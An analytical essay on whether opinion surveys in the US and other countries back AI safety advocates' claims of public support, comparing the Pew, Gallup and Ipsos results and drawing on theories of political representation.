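# What cross-national opinion surveys show about AI safety advocates' claim to speak for the public

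## What advocates claim about public support, and how surveys can test it

Safety advocates are people and organisations that campaign for limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear it could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. They also fear loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. Recent campaigns have focused on superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Advocates often say that the public supports them. Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries about AI, so outsiders can check at least part of that claim.

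The groups differ in what they do and in what they want. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 and with about 35 staff in the United States and Europe, organises open letters. ControlAI campaigns in the United Kingdom, and PauseAI presses governments to slow AI down. They propose three kinds of remedy, which are easily confused. Regulation means rules on AI, slowdown means deliberately slower development (a pause is a temporary halt), and prohibition means a ban on building certain systems. One organisation may want several of these at once. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), for example, lists measures ranging from licences and mandatory testing to a ban on AI that is smarter than humans.

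### The statements of 2023, 2025 and 2026

The best-known text is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so some of the people warning about AI were also building it. The preamble discusses experts and public figures and is meant to make a difficult worry easier to voice, but signing the statement did not amount to claiming that the public agreed.

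The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) claimed public support for the statement, saying that it "affirms growing public sentiment" and citing a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll gives little support for the word "global", since it covered only one country. It also doesn't show that people consider the risk a "priority", because they can think that something threatens humanity and still want their government to work on other things.

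Two years later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which refers to the public directly. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports almost 65,000 signatures within the month, and PauseAI's home page now gives more than 110,000.

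The statement makes strong public buy-in a condition for lifting the ban but not for imposing it, so a divided or indifferent public would leave the ban in place. It does not specify whose buy-in counts, how to measure it, or how strong it must be. The preamble, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes the opponents of a rush to superintelligence as "experts and public figures".

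The signatories defer to the public more than they speak for it, but the institute's press release, which its website now dates to March 2026, goes much further. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had polled only adults in the United States, who make up about one in thirty of the world's people.

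All the signatories of Pacing the Frontier (2026), an open letter published in July 2026, work for frontier AI companies. There were 1,134 of them at the launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had signed in 2023, signed again. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They do not demand a slowdown, and a reporter noted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories write that "society at large" may need the option to buy time, but they cite no poll and do not claim that most of the public agrees with them.

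Advocates make this claim more bluntly on campaign pages. ControlAI wrote of a "public mandate" after YouGov polled 2,344 British adults online over two days in January 2025. PauseAI's home page shows the share of "citizens" who want governments to slow AI down. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute promoted a Pro-Human AI Declaration on behalf of a coalition that "demands AI serve humanity, not the reverse".

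### Warning, agreeing and speaking for

Three claims run through these texts, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was warning the public about AI. He told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. No poll can refute a warning, which may be right even when hardly anyone believes it. Hendrycks made much the same point in the Center for AI Safety press release, remarking that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". A survey could find out little more than whether people had heard the warning.

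"The public agrees with us" is a factual claim about what people think. A poll can test it directly, as long as someone specifies which public is meant and what those people are said to agree with.

Advocates who say "we speak for the public" are claiming a relationship with the public that agreement alone does not create. A person may be terrified of AI and still want nothing to do with ControlAI. Calling the YouGov poll's results a "mandate" confuses agreement with permission to speak for people, because a mandate is given by voting and the respondents had only answered some questions.

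Political theorists have argued for decades over what the relationship consists of. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still the usual starting point. Of the four views of representation that Pitkin distinguished, according to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, two suit advocates who hold no office. On one view, to represent people is to act for them, which means working in their interest while staying responsive to them. On the other, it is to resemble them, in experience, say, or in interests. (Elections supply a further kind, but nobody can vote the Future of Life Institute out.)

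Advocates' best argument is that they act for others. Nearly everyone has an interest in staying alive, so an advocate might claim to act for humanity even where polls show that the public disagrees. Such an advocate would be a trustee, who follows their own judgement, rather than a delegate, who carries out instructions. Pitkin allowed for this independence but limited it. She held that the person represented is capable of judgement, and that the representative must act so that this person "does not object to what is done in his name". Lasting and widespread objection would therefore count against the advocate's claim, so surveys matter for a trustee too, though less than for a delegate.

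Resemblance is easier to measure. Surveys can capture representativeness in this sense, which is how closely advocates' beliefs, priorities and remedies match those of the people they say they speak for. The organisers in 2025 plainly wanted some resemblance, since they signed up Steve Bannon from the American right, Susan Rice from Barack Obama's administration, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. But political breadth within America doesn't make the list broad across countries, and with so many Nobel laureates and celebrities, it doesn't resemble any country's population.

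In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) rejected Pitkin's assumption that the represented already exist, with their own views and interests, before anyone speaks for them. Saward described representation as a claim that somebody makes and an audience accepts, rejects or disputes. Every such claim has a maker, a subject who stands for something, an object (the picture of the people concerned), a referent (the people themselves) and an audience. One of Saward's examples is the singer Bono, whom a speaker might present to Western politicians as the symbol of what debt-ridden societies need. In Aguirre's remark, the institute is both maker and subject. The object is a humanity that finds the race to superintelligence unacceptable, and the referent is some eight billion people, nearly all of whom the institute never asked. Governments and the press are the obvious audience.

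Surveys are useful when an advocate's picture of the public may differ from what the public thinks. Saward's example of a failed claim is Michael Howard, who led the British Conservatives into the 2005 election portraying voters as deeply concerned about immigration, a portrayal the result did not support. Saward also warned that such claims can silence the people they describe, because the claim-maker's version of their wishes replaces their own. Those people can always retort "who are you to tell me what I want?", and an opinion poll is one place to do so, though only by answering questions that somebody else wrote.

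The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also discusses, argues that people become informal representatives when others treat them as such, for instance by relying on their account of what a group wants. Something like this happened in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, where the reporter took the institute's poll as evidence that the American public was "broadly in agreement with the celebrity signatories". Transformer disclosed that the institute funds its publisher.

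### Four tests

Advocates are representative if people share their worry, rank it high and want the policies that advocates propose, and if this holds across countries.

Many people can worry about a problem that few consider a top priority. Suppose pollsters in an invented country interview 1,000 adults, and 700 say they worry about AI escaping human control. The same 1,000 then pick the three most important national problems from a list of fifteen. Prices, crime and health care come top, while AI comes twelfth, picked by 60 people. An advocate could truthfully report that 70% of adults are worried, and an opponent that 94% left AI off their list. At least 640 of the 700 worried people put three other problems ahead of AI.

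This public passes the agreement test but fails the priority test. The ranking doesn't show that AI is safe, but a politician who followed these voters would spend the year working on prices. The 70% agreement would not support a demand that extinction risk be a "priority" at the global or any other level.

Support for each remedy has to be measured separately because support for one policy does not carry over to another. Someone who wants rules for AI companies may dislike a pause, and a poll about banning superintelligence is little help in judging what people think of the pacing tools that company employees requested in 2026. How widely support must be shown depends on the claim. Tegmark's remark about Americans needs only American data, while Aguirre's about humanity needs data from many more countries. None of the tests has an agreed threshold. The 2025 statement does not set one either,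 so "strong" buy-in could mean 55% or 90%.

### Reading the surveys

How well a survey measures public opinion depends heavily on how pollsters find their respondents. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The research group Epoch AI (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults this way to reduce self-selection, the tendency of people with a particular interest or habit to put themselves forward. Everyone who signs a petition is self-selected, so 110,000 signatures are evidence of a movement but don't show what the public as a whole thinks.

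An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet. The polling firm usually weights their answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, gender, region and education. Weighting cannot correct for traits that the firm does not weight on. In a country where many people are offline, the panel may miss them altogether, and they are likely to be the people who have encountered AI least. In its survey for Google in several countries, Ipsos (2026) notes that margins of error do not apply to online samples of this type. It reports a "credibility interval" of plus or minus 3.8 percentage points for each country, before an adjustment for weighting.

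Online surveys can also use randomly selected participants. The Pew Research Center (2025) recruits its American panel by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly all U.S. adults a chance of selection. Most members answer online, and others can answer by phone with an interviewer.

Cross-national surveys usually report their results as a median. The Pew Research Center found in spring 2025 that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries had heard or read a lot about AI. This figure is the thirteenth of the 25 national percentages when they are put in order. It is not the share of all adults in those countries, because each country counts equally, whatever its population. A median also does not show how much countries differ. For example, 30, 33, 34, 35 and 36 have the same median as 5, 10, 34, 80 and 90. The test of spread therefore requires the separate national figures.

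Surveys also differ in whether answers are prompted, meaning that people choose from a list or respond to a risk the interviewer has named, or unprompted, meaning that people supply their own. After the 2008 American presidential election, researchers asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. According to the Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% of those who heard a list of five issues chose the economy, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words mentioned it. In the unprompted version, 43% named something that was not on the list. Prompting raised the economy's share by 23 points even during a financial crisis, so it could presumably have a larger effect on answers about AI extinction, which fewer people have on their minds. Prompted questions can still measure agreement, but they are weak evidence of how high a priority people give AI unless respondents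 have to choose between AI and other problems on the same list.

Surveys also need to establish what respondents mean by "AI". Before adding AI to its 2026 World Poll in more than 140 countries, the polling company Gallup held long trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants mostly took the term to mean chatbots, and that some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general. Advocates who cite worry about "AI" as worry about superintelligence may therefore be citing worry about something else, such as chatbots.

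Interviewers also asked participants whether AI left them more hopeful or more worried, and participants resisted this forced choice. One Indian woman called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man who proudly called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee also said of AI, "This thing is gonna kill us". Gallup dropped the either/or wording and now asks about each feeling separately.

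## Three readings of the same surveys

People draw three conclusions from much the same polls. Some think the public has endorsed the safety advocates (the endorsement reading). Others think the public has different worries from the advocates and ranks them differently (the mismatch reading). A third group denies that any poll could settle whether the advocates speak for the public (the no-mandate reading). Hardly anyone holds one of these readings in its pure form. For instance, the researchers who supply most of the evidence for a mismatch want strict AI rules themselves.

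### The endorsement reading

Two organisations that press for limits on advanced AI make this case from their own polls of Americans.

1. Large majorities want safeguards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards "whenever it was an option, no matter the alternative presented".
2. Hardly anyone wants unrestricted development. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found "only 5% in support of the status quo of fast, unregulated development".
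3. The majority crosses party lines. In the AI Policy Institute's words, "partisan differences are negligible".
4. A demand this large and this bipartisan is an instruction to the people in power.

One reading is that advocates who ask for binding limits are asking for what the public wants. The Future of Life Institute calls the polls "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders".

Neither organisation states the fourth premise, but the argument needs it to get from a percentage to a mandate. The conclusion is worded more carefully than ControlAI's phrase "public mandate". It gives the mandate to governments and companies, and the advocates only pass on the message. On this version, it hardly matters that nobody elected the Future of Life Institute, because the institute claims no authority of its own. Max Tegmark argued similarly in February 2026, when he urged lawmakers to write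 "overwhelmingly popular red lines" into law.

Both organisations wrote their own questions, and the answers presumably suited them. Other pollsters' results support at least the third premise. Shawn Patterson Jr. of the Annenberg Public Policy Center said of its American results that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue". The AI Policy Institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, sometimes including the counterargument, and support never fell below 59%. It concedes that the size of the majority depends on the question.

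None of the four premises mentions extinction, so someone who fears only fraud could accept them all. The AI Policy Institute described its standards as a way to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, but it offered them as a package, so we can't tell from the answers which part people liked. The premises also support some advocates more than others. The same voters preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems by three to one, which makes it harder for anyone campaigning for a ban to claim public support.

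Much the same pattern may hold outside America. An article in Social Europe discusses a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. The article describes publics "that already want regulation" and institutions that have yet to respond, and summarises the demand as "rules, not bans". However, all nine countries are fairly rich.

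### The mismatch reading

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the source of most of this case. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. They accept that AI might cause human extinction and want governments to act, so they have little motive to understate public support, though they have a different campaign strategy to promote.

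1. People worry about harms close to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and fraud, before they worry about extinction. Risks to "Jobs and Children have the highest potential to mobilize people", according to Trippenbach and colleagues.
2. AI "ranks low on public priority lists, despite widespread concern when prompted".
3. Three years of prominent extinction warnings "have not resulted in mass public mobilization".
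4. Much of Asia and Africa is hopeful about AI and has other fears. Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI in Nigeria, writes of the mood there that "the fear is not superintelligence".

Conclusion: advocates who put extinction first are voicing their own priorities and not the public's.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept the first three premises, but they do not assert the fourth or draw the conclusion. They conclude instead that campaigns should begin with harms that people already recognise. They surveyed the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and warn that attitudes may be very different in the Global South.

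Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction warnings fail. People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI systems that rapidly improve themselves feels unrealistic. They also engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These warnings did move the advocates, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that this makes the advocates unusual, which would make them bad judges of what moves other people. The researchers took all three explanations from research on other subjects and admit that they have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

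Anti-nuclear campaigning looks like a counterexample, since the 1983 film *The Day After* affected both public opinion and policy with a story of nuclear war. They answer that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were then within living memory. That may be right, but it implies that extinction warnings could start to work after a serious AI accident, which would give people the experience they now lack. In a conversation published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI matter more to voters and feared that the answer "is a crisis".

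Their best evidence is a test of messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw fifteen random sets of four and picked from each set the messages most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

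Respondents can't call every message compelling, so this method is good at ranking messages but doesn't show how persuasive they are in absolute terms. One message has to come last even if all 18 would persuade people to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate the result in their abstract, which calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", although respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, also a grim subject, did better than those about existential risk, perhaps because people discount remote dangers more than catastrophic ones.

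Google searches are weaker evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 but stayed rare. Searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides involving chatbots. The paper describes search data as volatile and not a sure sign of lasting mobilisation.

They propose to campaign on jobs and children, then press for rules that also limit catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. If the plan worked, advocates and the public would want the same laws for different reasons. The advocates would then pass the remedy test but still fail on priority, a much milder mismatch than the conclusion above suggests.

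### The charge that safety advocacy reflects Western priorities

A separate literature, much of it from Africa, addresses the fourth premise. Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) complains that the agenda "is increasingly measuring one category of risk while overlooking others". Safety institutes test whether powerful models can, for example, deceive people or help make weapons. Many of the harms to Africans arise later, when a bank, hospital or ministry uses a system. A credit-scoring system may shut informal workers out of finance, or a translation model may turn "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A model can pass every safety test in London and still cause such harms in a country whose courts and regulators are too weak to remedy them.

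Orembo asks "who gets to define what counts as a safety problem in the first place", but also calls the dangers of frontier models, including loss of human control, "legitimate concerns". The complaint is that the agenda is incomplete, and advocates could largely meet it by adding to that agenda.

Oladimeji gives a harsher reading, reporting that among Nigerian officials the language of existential risk "sounds abstract, Western, and frankly like someone else's problem". They fear a second economic colonisation, in which the value of Nigerian work and data goes to San Francisco while Nigeria gets the disruption. Even so, Oladimeji considers this fear relevant to safety and doesn't think countries have to choose between national interest and preventing catastrophe.

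In *Longtermism*, an opinion piece in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, Naudé (2022) attacked the school of thought that gives great weight to humanity's distant future. Naudé cited a 1995 growth model by the economists Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon, and concluded that existential risks are "rich-country and rich tech-elites concerns". This claim can be checked, because if Naudé is right, fear of extinction should be rarer in poor countries than in rich ones.

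Some writers on African policy argue instead that the continent should pay attention to AI safety. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) finds that some of the African governments most active on AI "lead with opportunity and relegate risk". It argues that Africa shouldn't be absent while other countries settle the safeguards, because early choices may be hard to undo. Cecil Abungu, coordinator of the Kenyan-led ILINA Program, and several co-authors make a case for concern in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) applies the word "safety" to threats to "both humanity and the environment", and warns that a technical focus will push social and economic harms aside.

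None of this is evidence about African publics, because Orembo writes as a policy specialist and Oladimeji describes conversations with officials. Critics who say Africans have other priorities are also making a representative claim, in Saward's sense, and surveys can test it in the same way. Governments' choices are no substitute for surveys. India replaced "safety" with "impact" as the theme of its AI summit in February 2026, which Hybrid Horizons, a newsletter, took as a deliberate rebuke to earlier summits. But the United States and 90 other countries signed the resulting declaration, so the signatures don't divide the West from everyone else.

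### The no-mandate reading

The scholars who supply this argument were not writing about AI, and no single one of them holds all of it.

1. Most people lack opinions as specific as survey questions require. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that people are torn over most political issues and answer from "whatever ideas are at the top of their heads".
2. Arbitrary changes in wording or context can therefore produce contradictory results. This makes it "impossible to discern meaningful public preferences on issues of public policy", as the political scientist Larry Bartels wrote in Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible*.
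3. Advocates can be right about a danger that the public dismisses.
4. Advocates hold no office, so the way to judge them is by how they use their influence. That nobody elected them is "beside the point", in the words of the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein.

Conclusion: surveys can neither give safety advocates a mandate nor take one away.

The first premise seems easy to support in the case of AI, because the word means so many things. In October 2025, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI* asked 500 American adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and then what they had been picturing. Among those who had thought only about AI's effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among those who had also considered society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed. The firm, which promotes its own method of AI-assisted interviewing,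 concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. But people who already disliked AI may instead have brought up society when the interviewer asked them to explain.

Political scientists still argue about the first premise. Some hold that most people do have real opinions and that clumsy questions hide them. Zaller and Feldman themselves thought surveys were useful, because if each answer is a draw from the ideas in someone's head, thousands of answers should show which ideas are common. Support for oversight varied by 19 points across the AI Policy Institute's eight wordings, but it never reversed. So Bartels's "impossible" seems too strong where opinion is lopsided, though it is more plausible where people split evenly or have never thought about the question.

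Pollsters can also give people time to form a view. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States in October 2025 to discuss proposals from Colorado's AI law, and compared them with control groups. The law covers algorithms that make decisions about consumers, a different subject from superintelligence. A deliberative poll also measures what people would think after a discussion that most of the public will never have.

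Questionnaires written by Western researchers may also be a poor way to test whether the safety agenda is too Western. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (Tahaei, Wilkinson et al., 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI. Only six had an author from the Global South, and 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage. Fourteen claimed representative samples, but the review found that they used the term so inconsistently that it created an "illusion of representation".

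The fourth premise doesn't depend on any of this. *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Rubenstein 2014) discusses a section of a 2010 American finance law that two campaign groups, Enough and Global Witness, helped to write. The section made companies show that their minerals had not contributed to conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Academics and activists, some of them Congolese, warned that mining companies would leave and that tens of thousands of miners would lose their livelihoods. Rubenstein judges that this largely happened, though Enough disputes it. Groups accused of representing the miners badly can answer that they never claimed to represent them. Rubenstein therefore prefers to treat such groups as holders of "quasi-governmental power" and to ask whether they misused it, either by damaging poor people's basic interests or by displacing others with a better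 claim to be heard.

Rubenstein suspected that parts of the argument would extend to other kinds of organisation, and the argument fits safety advocates reasonably well. An advocate who claims only to be giving a warning can't be accused of representing people badly, but is still accountable for the consequences if governments act on it. The argument also strengthens Orembo's complaint. If African researchers have no say in which risks safety institutes test for, a poll finding that Kenyans fear extinction would not change that.

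Surveys are still of some use. Rubenstein's list of misuses includes keeping the power to affect people's lives without any pressure to consider their interests and preferences, and advocates can't consider preferences without finding out what they are. Laura Montanaro, another political theorist, goes further and argues that self-appointed representatives sometimes represent people democratically. If she is right, evidence about what those people want should count for more.

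The third premise appeals most to experts, who may know of dangers that others can't assess. Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, accepts that representatives may know more than the people they represent. But he argues for a strong presumption against outsiders speaking for a group without deferring to it if the group has been oppressed and its oppressors justified this by calling it incapable of governing itself. Colonial rulers said this about the people of much of Africa and Asia. Outsiders can overcome the presumption only if the group authorises them and they stay in conversation with its members. People who answer a survey aren't authorising anyone to speak for them or having that conversation.

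### Where the readings part

All sides can accept that most Americans want some rules for AI and that few consider the issue their top priority. They disagree on five narrower questions.

The choice between these readings depends partly on how far worry about AI spreads beyond the United States, where the endorsement reading is strongest. Even in Mandate's survey, Social Europe reports, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. If Indians and Nigerians are as worried as Americans, the charge that advocates' priorities are Western is much weaker. If they aren't, advocates may have a fair claim to speak for Americans but a poor one to speak for humanity.

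The two camps' results on extinction seem to conflict, but neither shows how many people think it likely. The Future of Life Institute found that extinction was among the reasons against developing advanced AI that Americans supported most, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues found it the least motivating theme. The institute first described superhuman AI to its respondents and then had them rate reasons for not developing it, while the other team asked what would make people act. Someone can think extinction an excellent reason not to build advanced AI and still not sign a petition about it. Survey questions can also presuppose the risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts because many questions assumed an "existential-risk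 perspective".

The surveys can also be read for how highly voters rank AI among political issues. In an American poll that The Argument published, a quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct but did not treat AI as an important issue. A low rank may matter less if the people who care about AI will change their vote over it. Social Europe calls AI a "low-salience but high-intensity" issue, meaning that a party can't build a coalition on it but could lose one over it.

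Which advocates benefit depends on which remedies the public prefers. A public that wants safety tests and legal liability supports some of what ControlAI asks for, but this does not settle the case for prohibition. Those preferences would also suit Trippenbach and colleagues, who expect such rules to reduce catastrophic risks regardless of why voters want them.

Critics who cite AI's low rank among voters' concerns rely on polls as much as advocates who cite large majorities for regulation. Neither side can use the answers if a different wording would reverse them.

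## How worried the world is: the large surveys and why they disagree

In September 2026, two large American pollsters published surveys that seemed to contradict each other. The Pew Research Center published its survey of 37 countries on 17 September, in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026). Pessimism about jobs led in 34 of those countries. Gallup published its own 37-country survey five days later. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) summed up Gallup's results as optimism outweighing concern, with positive feelings about AI leading in 34 countries.

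A safety advocate could quote Pew and an opponent could quote Gallup, and both would be quoting accurately. The agreement test is whether people share the advocates' worry, and applying it requires looking at what each pollster asked.

### What the pollsters asked

Pew Research Center began its international series with *How People Around the World View AI*, a 25-country survey published in October 2025. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April of that year, and 5,023 Americans in June. Interviewers phoned people in thirteen countries, most of them rich, and met them face to face in ten others, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil. Australians and Americans answered through randomly recruited panels. Because so many interviews took place in person or by phone, the samples include people who rarely or never go online.

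For *Concern and excitement about AI*, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel, and offered three answers. Across the countries, a median of 42% said they were equally concerned and excited, 34% were more concerned than excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. "Equally" was the most common answer in 15 countries, and "more excited" was the most common in none.

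In the 2026 survey, the median was 37% for "more concerned" and 41% for "equally", according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Two press accounts disagree about how many of the 37 countries lean towards excitement, but neither lists more than five. TechSpot names only Israel. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency АПН, adds Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. Some of those leads may be too small to be statistically reliable, which would explain TechSpot's shorter list.

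Pew took its title from a different question, on whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. A median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 13% little difference and 9% more jobs, while 25% were not sure. Nigerians were almost evenly split, and "not sure" was the most common answer in Thailand and the Philippines. АПН reports that people in every country surveyed were also more likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it.

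Gallup included questions about AI in the 2026 World Poll in partnership with Microsoft, and the September report covers the first 37 countries. Lau and Nugroho explain that interviewers define AI by its common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and name tools familiar in each country. Respondents who have never heard of AI skip the questions about use and attitudes. The rest answer yes or no to each of several feelings about AI, including happy, sad and worried.

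*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports median awareness of 81%. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Microsoft sells AI products and so has an interest in an optimistic result, but the yes-or-no format lets people report worry as easily as happiness.

The third series is the Ipsos AI Monitor. In 2026 Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries. It asked whether they agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous and, separately, whether they agreed that these products and services make them excited. On average across the countries, 50% were nervous and 51% were excited. Like Pew's medians, these averages count every country equally.

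| | Pew 2026 | Gallup 2026 | Ipsos 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Increased use of AI in daily life | AI, defined by common uses and named tools | Products and services using AI |
| Answers | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | Yes or no to each feeling | Agree or disagree with each feeling |
| Respondents | Adults in general | Adults who have heard of AI | Adults online |
| Countries | 37 | 37 | 32 |
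| Result | 37% more concerned, 41% equally both | Positive feelings lead in 34 countries | 50% nervous, 51% excited |

### How Pew and Gallup reached opposite headlines

Suppose that a teacher uses a chatbot to plan lessons, enjoys it, and expects AI to leave some pupils without work. Both pollsters call.

1. Pew asks about jobs over the next 20 years. The teacher expects fewer, which counts towards Pew's headline.
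2. Pew asks about AI in daily life. The teacher feels equally concerned and excited, and so counts for neither side.
3. Gallup asks about separate feelings. The teacher says yes to happy and yes to worried, adding one to each total.
4. Gallup asks whether AI will improve the teacher's daily life. The teacher says it will, which counts towards Gallup's optimism.

These answers are compatible, since a person can like a technology and still think it will put other people out of work. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of headline, because Pew led with a forecast about jobs and Gallup led with feelings.

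That doesn't explain everything, because Pew and Gallup also differ on how people feel about AI. Concern is more common than excitement in nearly all of Pew's countries, while positive feelings are more common than negative ones in nearly all of Gallup's.

Pew's middle option is the obvious suspect. It takes in about two-fifths of respondents, which leaves the other two answers looking small. In 2025 the gap between concern and excitement was 18 points and the "equally" group was more than twice that size. If Pew had made those people choose, excitement could have come out ahead, but only if they had broken for it by more than five to two. (This treats the medians as if they were one country's results, which is only roughly right.)

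Gallup, however, let people report both feelings. In an imaginary country of 100 adults with Pew's 2025 results, 34 would be mainly concerned, 42 equally concerned and excited, and 16 mainly excited, while 8 would not answer. Suppose they were instead asked two yes-or-no questions, one about worry and one about happiness. If the 42 said yes to both and the others reported only their main feeling, 76 people would be worried and 58 happy. Both figures are much higher than the original 34 and 16, but the worried still outnumber the happy by 18.

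Some of the mainly concerned will also say they are happy about AI, and some of the mainly excited will also say they are worried. If half of each group does so, 84 people are worried and 75 are happy, which halves the gap. As long as both groups report their weaker feeling at the same rate, the gap can close but cannot reverse. Happiness can come out ahead only if the mainly concerned report happiness at a higher rate than the mainly excited report worry. The question format can therefore explain why Gallup's respondents look more cheerful than Pew's, but something else must have helped to put happiness ahead of worry.

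The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that respondents had different things in mind. Pew asked about "the increased use" of AI in daily life, a change happening to society whether or not the respondent wants it. Gallup's definition brings to mind a tool that the respondent may have chosen to use. In Gallup's trial interviews, a British participant was "not so worried for myself" but worried about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. Second Raven's American respondents were also far more positive when they thought only about individuals.

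Gallup's own results also show less optimism about AI's effect on society than about its effect on people's own lives. In 25 of the 37 countries, most adults who are aware of AI think it will improve their daily lives, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). A majority expects a positive effect on the country as a whole in only 18. Very few respondents were optimistic when Pew asked about national employment. The comparison is loose, because the pollsters covered different countries and Pew offered a "not sure" answer, but the results are consistent with people liking what AI does for them and being less sure about what it will do to everyone else.

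The wording may matter too. "Concerned" is a mild word, and someone who is happy using a chatbot can choose it without feeling sad or even very worried.

Gallup's decision to leave out people who have never heard of AI probably made a smaller difference, though it does make the majorities sound larger than they are. In a country where 81% of adults are aware of AI, 55% of those aware is less than 45% of all adults, and about 62% of them would have to be optimistic to make up half of all adults. But leaving people out can change which feeling is more common only if they would have given a definite answer the other way. Pew found that people who knew less about AI were less likely to be mainly excited in many countries, and less likely to answer at all in a few. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard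 a little. The filter therefore probably tilts Gallup's results slightly towards optimism.

The Pew and Gallup lists of 37 countries also differ. Pew's includes Germany and France. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote Gallup's report, told Gault in September that he had not yet seen results from either country. He described worry about AI as mainly Western, so adding more of western Europe might well make Gallup's overall results more negative.

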